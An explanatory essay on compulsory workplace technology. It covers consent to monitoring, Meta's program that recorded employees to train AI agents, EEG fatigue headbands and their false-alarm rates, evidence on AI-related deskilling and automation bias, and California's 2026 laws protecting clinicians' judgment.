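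Chowdhary and colleagues leave open whether meaningful consent to such products is possible. Their study identifies kinds of obstacle but doesn't measure how common they are. The participants were highly educated, all were white or Asian, and most worked in technology. The app they discussed was optional and hypothetical, so they risked nothing by criticising it. A typical claims handler would probably know less about the software and have more to fear from refusing it. Her click in the autumn meets none of the five conditions. Asking for permission repeatedly might not help, because people who face too many consent forms tend to agree to everything.

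A companion study, *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?* (Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2023), used storyboards to interview a wider range of people. The 33 interviewees included some who could influence whether a company bought such technology. Interviewees worried that managers would use wellbeing data for other purposes, even against the workers it described. They also pointed out that what the software measured as "wellbeing" might not match what they meant by the word. A worker could give informed and specific consent to one use, then find that the employer was using the data for another.

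More recent evidence suggests that many employers don't ask workers for consent at all. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, describes an October 2026 report by a coalition of research and labour organisations in California, which names dozens of platforms that collect data on workers, often without their knowledge or consent. Workers with the least power are also the least able to refuse monitoring, and Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that the more intrusive kinds tend to be tested on them.

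### Recording staff to train AI agents

In April 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, installed software on its American employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional pictures of the screen. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, how people use computers, not to assess the staff. An internal memo said that staff could help by "just doing their daily work", The Next Web reported. Documents that Reuters reviewed showed that the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites, according to TechSpot.

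Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. But when an employee asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was "no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. The article also reports that Meta could not run the program in Europe because of privacy and worker protections there. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people.

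More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's tracking program. They feared it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports that in June Meta let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to apply for exemptions. Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, according to heise online's *After protests*.

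Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the program. It was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The employees had been right about the risk to their privacy before anyone could prove it. Meta has not explained how it used the data, and Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found that accounts conflict on whether the data was used to train any model.

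The fear of replacement was also reasonable. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, and cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents performed worse than it had hoped. If the agents had performed better, more of the workers they were meant to learn from might have lost their jobs.

Suppose the insurer made a similar program optional and asked the claims handler to join. Withdrawing would be less effective than with ordinary monitoring, because the insurer could delete her recordings but could not easily remove what a model had already learned from them. The recordings would also capture claimants' medical letters and messages from colleagues, and she can't consent on their behalf. If the insurer kept the raw recordings, a later manager might use them in her performance reviews despite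 a promise not to, so the promise would need to be enforceable.

The insurer can fairly expect an experienced handler to show a trainee how she assesses a damaged kitchen, since it has always expected experienced staff to train new ones and it owns the files she produces. The same reasoning may well cover an instruction to write a guide to difficult claims, but it covers continuous recording less well. A trainee learns from what she chooses to explain, needs a wage and can do only one person's work, whereas an agent trained on her recordings could settle claims for the whole office at once. If the agent succeeds, the insurer gains a great deal from her skill, so she could reasonably ask for a share of the gain. One participant in the Amellio study similarly wanted to be treated "like a shareholder" in return for data.

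Individual consent protects the handler's privacy better than it protects her job. If recordings from 100 of the 400 handlers are enough to train the agent, the insurer can offer £500 to anyone who volunteers. Each volunteer can correctly reason that the agent will exist whether or not she takes the money. The 300 who decline keep their screens private, but they forgo the £500 and are in as much danger of losing their jobs as the volunteers.

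## How brain-sensing devices at work function

The insurer wants a headband that can detect when the claims handler is losing concentration. An EEG headband measures tiny voltages on her skin, and software uses them to estimate her concentration, which no sensor can measure directly. The estimate may be good enough to warn a sleepy lorry driver but still be a poor basis for judging someone at a desk.

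### From voltage to fatigue level

Large groups of nerve cells near the surface of the brain produce voltages that reach the scalp, usually at less than a ten-thousandth of a volt. Hospitals record them with many electrodes and a conductive gel. Workplace devices use a few dry sensors, because few workers would put gel in their hair before a shift. The best documented is SmartCap, now sold as the LifeBand, which fits inside a hard hat or cap and touches the forehead with conductive thread.

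Blinks and facial muscles also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's, so the software has to filter them out. Researchers at the University of Chile had 15 volunteers wear a SmartCap and medical EEG equipment at the same time. They found the SmartCap's signal reliable, but warned that forehead sensors also pick up muscle activity. Chewing gum is a particular problem because the interference is continuous. Bongers (2015) released the researchers' report for the manufacturer in *SmartCap Validation*.

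The software then measures the signal's strength in each of several frequency bands. *From Haul Trucks to Control Rooms* (Tetzlaff, 2026) gives the usual interpretation.

| Band | Cycles per second | Associated state |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 | Sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 | Drowsiness, early sleep |
| Alpha | 8–13 | Relaxed wakefulness |
| Beta | 13–30 | Alert, active thinking |
| Gamma | 30–100 | Higher mental functions |

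As people get drowsy, their brainwaves become slower and larger, but the frequency bands are only a rough guide to drowsiness. *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation* (van Klaren, Maij and colleagues, 2024) used sensors around the ear and found stronger alpha waves in 12 people after a short night and a day of office work. Alpha waves also get stronger when people close their eyes. *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes* (Bennett, 2026) used that effect to test a fabric headband, which performed about as well as a commercial EEG cap on ten people. A device that relied on alpha waves alone could classify a handler as tired when she had only shut her eyes to remember a phone call.

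To infer a person's state from these frequency bands, developers train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which state from recordings that people have labelled. Developers have to choose what counts as drowsy. They may ask volunteers how sleepy they feel, count blinks and yawns, or time reactions. According to *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025), the EU uses a self-rating scale as its criterion for driver drowsiness, while some Chinese standards use blinking and yawning. Two classifiers could disagree about the same driver because their developers defined drowsiness differently.

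Brain signals also differ from person to person. When the Chilean researchers compared two miners on night shifts, SmartCap reported very different fatigue levels for them. The researchers could not tell whether one man was more tired or just had a different EEG.

The last step is deciding what to do. SmartCap reported a level from 2 to 4, based on the previous 12 seconds of signal. *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a case study from the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a headband whose drivers see their level on a screen in the cab. If they stay at level 4 for two minutes, an alarm goes to the employer, which decides whether to make them pull over. The National Mining Association, an American trade body, describes a stricter arrangement at the Cortez mine, where the system alerted a supervisor after three high-fatigue alerts without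 a break.

### How many alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of drowsy moments that a device detects, and specificity is the share of alert moments when it correctly gives no alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all moments, drowsy or alert, that it classifies correctly, and it can be very misleading. If drivers are drowsy 1% of the time, a broken device that never sounds an alarm is 99% accurate.

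Suppose a haulage firm's 100 drivers each work a ten-hour shift, for a total of 60,000 driver-minutes, and are drowsy for 600 of those minutes. The firm's device judges each minute separately, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Device alerts | Device stays silent | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver is drowsy** | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| **Driver is awake and alert** | 2,970 | 56,430 | 59,400 |

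About 85% of the 3,510 alerts are false, although the device is right about 95% of the time. If *p* is the share of time that drivers are drowsy, then:

precision = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

If drivers on a night shift were drowsy 10% of the time, only a third of the same device's alerts would be false. On the original shift, the device would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half its alerts to be true.

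The Chilean researchers did a similar calculation with results from an earlier SmartCap test at Monash University in Australia. Volunteers had to respond to a repeated signal, and in 6.25% of the data they missed at least four signals in a row, which almost certainly meant they were asleep. At a setting sensitive enough to catch every such lapse, 80% of alarms would have been false, compared with 74% at a setting that caught about 95% of lapses. The researchers cautioned that these figures don't transfer directly to the field, where the product combines its readings differently. They also thought an alarm could correctly indicate that a driver was at risk even if no lapse followed.

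*Fatigue Levels*, by the manufacturer SmartCap Technologies, explains that level 4 means a raised risk of a microsleep (a few seconds of involuntary sleep), not that one had happened or was about to happen. That is a sensible warning to give a driver, but she would find it hard to dispute in a disciplinary meeting, because staying awake all shift doesn't prove that her risk was normal.

Makers can cut false alarms by having the device wait for stronger or longer signs of fatigue, but it will then miss more real cases. *Advancements and Challenges in Fatigue Risk Management in the Mining Industry* (Tetzlaff, 2025) reports one SmartCap alarm per 22 operator hours. At that rate, the haulage firm would get about 45 alarms in its 1,000 driver-hours, few enough for a control room to deal with. The rate doesn't measure how many sleepy drivers the device missed. Tetzlaff is a scientist at Wenco,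 which sells SmartCap.

Recent research has made more progress on handling differences between people than on testing devices outside the laboratory. Jang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, built a classifier that adjusts to a new driver as the signal comes in, without a calibration session first. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, averaged 81.73%. If the two were equal, the classifier would miss about 18% of drowsy periods, and about 18% of its alerts would be false. But the data came from a driving simulator, and precision would fall on a real road if drowsiness were rarer there.

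Independent checks of the devices in working conditions are scarce. Bongers, the SmartCap executive who released the Chilean report, acknowledged in *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* that laboratory validation studies are rarely independent and that no standard method exists for validating the devices in the field.

### Where employers use the devices

Mining has the clearest record of regular use. EU-OSHA describes a company that in 2012 required the operators of 83 haul trucks to wear a headband. Alarms went to a central control room, and EU-OSHA reports that fatigue incidents fell almost to zero. There was no comparison with trucks whose operators did not wear headbands, so extra attention to fatigue may account for some of the fall.

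TimminsToday's *Wearables aiding mine truck drivers in battling on-the-job fatigue* (2022) describes a trial at the Mexican operations of Torex, a gold mining company, in which 17 volunteer drivers wore a LifeBand. All of them agreed to continue afterwards, but because they had volunteered, this is weak evidence of what other operators would have chosen. Torex then gave the band to another 55 operators and planned to add 103 more. It eventually wanted to make the band mandatory protective equipment, but without punishing anyone who declined. Supervisors were to ask reluctant workers, "What can we do today to help you wear it more?" A driver who hears that question every morning might reasonably doubt that declining has no consequences.

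The vendor plans to expand to desk workers next. Tetzlaff's 2026 study included control-room employees, who she found had a sustained, heavy mental workload, and her 2025 presentation listed office-based roles among the opportunities for expansion. Office use has otherwise been limited to experiments like those at SAP, Dell and JLL. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes consumer headphones with 12 EEG sensors that give the wearer live feedback on focus and fatigue. If the handler bought a pair herself, her employer would not see her scores unless she shared them.

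The most dramatic claims come from China and are the hardest to confirm. In 2018 the South China Morning Post's *‘Forget the Facebook leak’* reported that production workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wore caps that monitored their brainwaves, and management used the data to adjust the pace of work. It also reported that more than a dozen factories and businesses had adopted Neuro Cap, a government-funded project at Ningbo University. Jin Jia, an associate professor at the university's business school, said that when the system raised a warning, managers asked the worker to take a day off or move to a less critical post. An official at a power company with about 40,000 employees credited the company's programme with 2 billion yuan of extra profit since 2014, but refused to give details.

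MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers' privacy* called the profit claim "incredibly doubtful" and said the technology probably did not work, because the link between EEG signals and emotion is unclear. The same newspaper article described caps for drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai railway, which their maker advertised as more than 90% accurate. The broken device in the haulage example would be more accurate than that. Some Chinese workers very probably wore such caps, but nobody has shown that the caps could detect rage or anxiety, or that the practice became common.

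More recent Chinese sources describe industrial use mainly as a goal. In September 2025 an employee of the device maker Neuracle still spoke of "potential applications in construction safety", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Conference showcases China's advances in BCI technology* (2025). The same year, seven government bodies published a plan for brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer. The plan, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025), calls for faster adoption in manufacturing by 2027.

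### Devices that stimulate the brain

These devices only read brain activity. Others send a weak electric current through the scalp to change how the brain works, a technique called transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). The Australian Human Rights Commission reports that people already use tDCS to fight fatigue during the workday.

Evidence that transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) improves work is thin. In 2014 McIntire and colleagues, working with the US Air Force, reported that sleep-deprived volunteers who received tDCS stayed more vigilant than those who had caffeine. A year later, Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking, though other researchers disputed their methods. Both papers dealt with laboratory tasks, which are very different from months of settling claims. An employer that required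 stimulation would be asking staff to accept a change to their brain activity in return for a benefit it could not promise.

### What the wearer cannot know

Before the handler agrees to wear a headband, she could ask what data it stores, which matters more than how many sensors it has. The headband in EU-OSHA's case study sends only a serial number and a fatigue level to the cloud, and the employer matches the number to a name separately. Later software could do little with years of fatigue levels except look for trends, but a company that keeps the raw signal can analyse it again whenever a better classifier appears. The Chilean researchers used a special SmartCap that transmitted raw EEG, so the maker could change what the ordinary version sends.

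In *When Your Boss Is Tracking Your Brain* (Marcus, 2023), Nita Farahany said that companies upload most data from brain-sensing devices to cloud servers and keep it indefinitely. She imagined an employer comparing a worker's brain at 23 and at 43 to decide whether she was still worth employing. The insurer could not honestly describe this use to the handler today, because it doesn't know what software will exist in twenty years. Her consent to storing the raw signal would therefore be uninformed even if the insurer told her everything it knew. The risk is limited because no future program can recover what a few forehead sensors never recorded. A rule requiring the signal to be deleted within seconds would remove most of the remaining risk.

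Raw EEG could contain signs of epilepsy, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, according to *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024). A headband used only to detect sleepiness may not identify these signs, but the wearer can't check whether it does.

Fatigue scores can also reveal a worker's health problems, even without the raw signal. EU-OSHA reports that between 4% and 7% of a workforce typically account for 75% of risk events, and that some users discover through their alarms that they have sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. If the pattern held among the insurer's 400 handlers, managers would soon notice the same 16 to 28 names. Tetzlaff lists medication, alcohol, mental health and caring for relatives among the reasons people differ, so a supervisor might guess at the cause and get it wrong. Workers in the industry use the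 phrase "get tired and get fired" for losing a job this way, but finding sleep apnoea could be very good for a worker, so long as she hears about it first and keeps her job.

### The safety case

Tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness. The Chilean researchers point out that people short of sleep may not notice their own errors, which is the best argument for using a device rather than a rule telling drivers to stop when they feel sleepy. EU-OSHA cites an estimate that fatigue raises the risk of an accident by about 62%. An article on the technology site Verdict says it is difficult to put a driver's mental privacy ahead of public safety when the vehicle is a 40-ton truck. Even a device with many false alarms might be worth having in such a truck, since a false alarm leads only to a short break, while undetected fatigue could kill several people. But this holds only if drivers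 take the alarms seriously, and EU-OSHA warns that frequent false alarms may lead workers to ignore them.

A strong case for detecting fatigue does not by itself justify reading brainwaves, because software can also look for drowsiness in how a vehicle moves. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) reports 88% accuracy for the best of four such methods, although several results differed significantly from those originally published for the methods. Tetzlaff argues that EEG is the only direct measure of fatigue and can warn of microsleeps that happen with the eyes open. If independent tests confirmed this, a mine would have a good reason to prefer the EEG headband to a less intrusive system.

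Some of the benefit doesn't depend on identifying anyone. At Torex, drivers were more prone to fatigue at certain points on the route, such as where trucks idled before dumping, and better lighting alone might have helped. The mine could have found those places from the crew's combined data.

At a claims desk, the headband would also be used to measure attention, which is harder to measure than drowsiness. Drowsiness ends in sleep or a missed signal, which researchers can check, but no equally clear sign shows that someone is attending properly to a claim for a flooded kitchen. A handler might stare at the wall because she is bored or because she has spotted a fraud. If the insurer is worried about tired handlers making mistakes, it could have a second person check the large settlements, which would catch errors from any cause.

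## What required AI use does to skill and judgment

A second person who checks large settlements protects claimants only if she can tell a sound figure from a bad one. The claims handler can, because she spent twelve years working out figures herself. A compulsory copilot could cause deskilling. A recruit who relies on it may never learn to value a damaged kitchen, and an experienced handler may get worse at it through lack of practice. Either of them may also accept a wrong recommendation when she would have reached the right figure alone, which psychologists call automation bias. Even a skilled, sceptical handler may have more drafts to approve than she can check.

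### Learning a skill with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran the most direct experiment on working adults, for the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers, who had all used the Python language for more than a year, two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which could write the full answer to both tasks on request. The other half had no AI. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150, gave them up to 35 minutes and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

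In Anthropic's own summary, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17, but large either way. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill a programmer supervising an AI needs most. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned.

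They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
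| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Took the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the high scorers may have been more motivated to begin with. Even if the results hold, most of those who used the assistant well scored about the same as people who had no assistant. Pasting in the assistant's code was the fastest method and one of the worst for learning, which matters if an employer judges its staff on speed.

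The quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. The study also tested a 2024 chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which write code without the programmer having to compose questions. A programmer with a 2026 agent may also need to know less about Trio, but she would still need to know enough to notice the agent's mistakes.

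Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments on learners that found both losses and gains in skill. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand secondary-school students access to GPT-4, a 2023 model, for maths practice. It raised their practice scores by 48%, but in a later exam without it they did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers did better still in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. In a 2026 experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without it, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted a week. In 2026 trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found a loss that would move an average person down to about the 34th percentile.

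In both 2026 studies, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work. Fan points out that participants chose what to ask for, so stronger learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Bastani's comparison is more reliable on this point because students were randomly assigned to a version.

AI can also teach by criticising. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise empathetic conversation while an AI assessed their attempts, and the participants improved by nearly one standard deviation, a large effect. An insurer that wanted its claims handlers to be kinder on the phone could use AI this way, and the handlers would probably keep some of what they learned.

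Two workplace studies also had different results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents at a software company that introduced a tool in 2020 and 2021 to suggest replies, using the GPT-3 family of models. The agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour. When the tool broke down, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before it arrived, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. Wiles and colleagues, whose work Shen and Tamkin describe, gave consultants without technical training AI help with data science. The consultants could do much more with the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton, but not once they lost access to it. The results may differ because support agents can reuse the good replies they read, while consultants can paste in working code without understanding it.

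### Losing a skill through lack of practice

There is much less evidence that experienced people lose their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this among clinicians in only one study. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that do colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The study covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

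That is about a fifth fewer patients, and the fall happened quickly and among experts. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the season or a change in the kind of patient might explain some of the fall.

In June 2026 a Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

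| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors neither gained from the software nor lost skill. The inexperienced ones found more polyps while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors' detection rate after the software was removed was no different from their rate before they had it, so they had neither got worse nor learned much. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with such software, but it used past records from only six doctors.

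The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, close to the fall at the Polish centres. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the software entirely, while the Polish doctors still used it on other patients. Doctors who alternate may get used to the marks on the screen and look less carefully when the marks are absent. Both groups used image-recognition software for one narrow task, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a copilot that reads files and drafts letters.

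If deskilling does happen to claims handlers, it affects their consent to whatever the employer requires next. Under several theories of coercion, it matters whether a worker has a reasonable alternative to giving in. A handler's skill helps her get a job at another insurer, so after three years of approving a copilot's figures, she could have fewer alternatives when the headband arrives than she had when the copilot did. This depends on what other insurers want. If they all use copilots, they may value experience with one more than the old skill. But nobody could have told her in the first spring which would happen, so she could not have given informed consent to this risk when she agreed to the copilot.

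### Accepting wrong advice

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s with pilots in mind. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, which students without it mostly noticed. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions when their other instruments contradicted them.

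Faulty AI can mislead trained professionals too. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases, some with the help of an image-reading AI. Without AI the clinicians were right 73% of the time, and a sound model improved this slightly. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell to 62%. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on did not restore their accuracy. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a legislator who used the 73% and 62% figures to argue for a bill on clinicians' judgment. The clinicians were answering a survey, so no manager was timing them or counting how often they disagreed with the AI.

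Generative AI can have the same effect on people in offices. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4 in 2023. On tasks the model could do, the consultants completed about 12% more work. The researchers also set a business problem designed so that the model would get it wrong, and consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without. A 2026 model would probably solve that problem, but it will fail at others, and its users may find it harder to predict which ones.

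Lee and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it. People who were more confident in the AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported putting in more. Self-reports are a rough measure of thinking, and the survey can't show whether trust in the AI caused the lower effort. Some of the lower effort was probably sensible, since tasks such as writing a meeting reminder need little scrutiny. The survey covered only regular users, and the tools dated from about 2024.

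*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, a 2025 workshop report, says people may stop thinking critically when they have little confidence in their own knowledge of a subject. If so, deskilling would make automation bias worse. A handler who is no longer sure what a new kitchen costs has less reason to question the copilot's figure, and so gets less practice at judging costs herself. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research on "over-reliers", who put in less effort when AI advises them and feel they have less agency and choice. Such a worker could find it hard to tell whether she agreed with the copilot or was only letting it decide.

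### More output than anyone can check

Automation bias can occur when a person has all the time she needs, but a separate problem arises when she lacks time. People in Lee's survey reported spending less time gathering information and more time verifying it, a shift that *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes as moving from "doing" to "overseeing". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this problem in 1983, when factories were installing automatic controls. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails, so she gets the hardest cases and the least practice.

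The handler can send out more wrong letters with the copilot than without it, even though the copilot has a lower error rate. Working by hand, she settles 10 files a day and gets 8% of them wrong, an average of 0.8 wrong letters. With the copilot, her employer expects 40 files a day, and the copilot gets 5% of them wrong, an average of 2. Checking a file properly takes 25 minutes, so in a seven-hour day she can check 14 properly and has under three minutes for each of the other 26. If she catches four-fifths of the errors in the files she checks properly and none in the rest, about 1.44 wrong letters go out each day, compared with 0.8 when she works by hand.

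A claimant's risk of getting a wrong letter has fallen from 8% to 3.6%, so the insurer can truthfully say that its service has improved. But the handler now signs almost twice as many wrong letters as before. If the insurer set the pace at 14 files a day, she could check them all and only 1% of the letters would be wrong, but 26 more claimants would wait each day for their money. Either pace could be reasonable, but the insurer chooses it, and a handler can check every file properly only by missing her target.

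### Required use and chosen use

None of these studies compares people who had to use a tool with people who chose to. Lee and colleagues surveyed people who already used AI every week, and the doctors in the Norwegian trial agreed to take part. Shen and Tamkin assigned half their programmers to the AI group and prompted them to use the assistant. That is closer to a mandate, but nobody's job depended on it, and about a third of them never asked the assistant to write code. Gong and colleagues studied a real quota at MedTech, but they compared a heavy quota with a lighter one and measured queries and sales, not skill.

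In 1989 Fred Davis proposed that people adopt a computer system if they find it useful and easy to use. Venkatesh and Davis tested an extended version of this model in 2000 at four organisations, two of which required staff to use the system. The expectations of bosses and colleagues directly affected people's intention to use the system only where use was compulsory, and this effect faded within months as people came to know the system. Brown and colleagues, who studied a bank that made its staff adopt a new computer system, argued in 2002 that models based on voluntary use fit poorly where employees have no choice. This research explains why people use a system, but it does not show how using one affects their ability to work without it.

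A mandate could therefore have effects that the experiments missed. It brings in people who would otherwise not use the tool, and these may include some of the most skilled, who have less to gain. In Norway, the experienced doctors did not benefit from the software. A mandate can also change how people use the tool. MedTech's staff could meet their quota as easily with repeated questions as with thoughtful ones, and a handler with a target of 40 files has a strong incentive to paste and move on. Mandates also last for years, while the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment worked for about an hour.

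Some of these effects might favour mandates. People left to themselves often choose the easier option. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. An employer that controls the tool can require the version that gives hints, or have recruits write down their own figure before they see the copilot's. Bastani's results suggest that such a rule could protect learning better than free choice. These rules slow the work, however, and mandates that count queries or hours reward heavier use instead.

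### Who answers for the error

If the AI copilot misreads a policy and the claims handler approves its letter, a claimant may lose money he needed for repairs. He can usually recover it from the insurer, because in both American and English law an employer is generally liable to outsiders for its employees' negligence at work. The handler is accountable to the insurer, and her performance review may record the mistake as hers because her name is on the letter and the log shows that she pressed "approve".

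The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protect the system and its designers.

People normally blame someone for a mistake only if she could have known about it and avoided it. A handler with under three minutes a file could do neither for most of the files she signs. An employer could reply that she is a professional, that she vouches for a letter by signing it, and that nobody will check anything if compulsory tools remove responsibility. This is right about the 14 files she had time for. It would be fair to hold her to account for careless checking in the time she was given, and the insurer for errors that its pace made impossible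 to catch. The insurer could make this division visible by letting her mark a file as unchecked, which would also tell the claimant what her signature meant.

Licensed professionals have more to lose, because they answer to a regulator or a court as well as an employer. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced a law that bars lawyers from fully handing over core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. A junior lawyer at a firm that requires AI could then have to use the tool but be legally barred from leaving the work to it, and she can meet both requirements only if the firm gives her time to check the output.

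### California's protection for clinicians' judgment

California also passed a law in 2026 about tools that advise on patient care, such as software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Clinics, doctors' offices and hospitals must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when such a tool informs patient care. They may not use AI to perform, by itself, a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Regulators enforce these rules. The law exempts appointment reminders and other communication that involves no professional judgment.

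An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a tool's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers. The state's hospitals opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the California Hospital Association lists its position on the final version as neutral.

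The law requires a hospital to leave room for a nurse's judgment, but it gives her little help if her manager punishes her for using it. The June version of a second bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely because she had overridden a tool's advice or relied on it, and would have let her complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. It also addressed the crumple zone by preventing a hospital or developer sued by a patient over a harmful tool from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it. The defendant could still ask the court to weigh the clinician's share of the fault.

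Nurses' unions supported both bills. National Nurses United argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that corporations wanted machines to overrule nurses. A rule against retaliation might also protect a nurse who carelessly ignored good advice, so legislators added that nurses must still meet the normal standard of care.

Newsom vetoed the second bill. According to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026), unions won seven of the nine AI bills they backed that year, and both of the vetoed bills would have protected health care workers. Azra Bihorac explains in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the governor objected to making the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which lie outside that office's expertise. The objection is fair, because deciding whether a nurse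 was right to override a sepsis alert takes medical knowledge, but it is a reason to send the question to a clinical body rather than veto the bill. Bihorac also notes that the veto message did not discuss the bill's liability provision.

California already protects hospital staff who report unsafe care, so a nurse who complains that a tool is dangerous has some protection. A nurse who quietly overrides the tool thirty times a month and then gets a poor review would have a harder case. She could argue that a hospital which marks people down for overriding has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment, but the hospital's regulator would have to act on that. The new law covers only health care, so it does not protect a claims handler.

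### When refusing the tool does the harm

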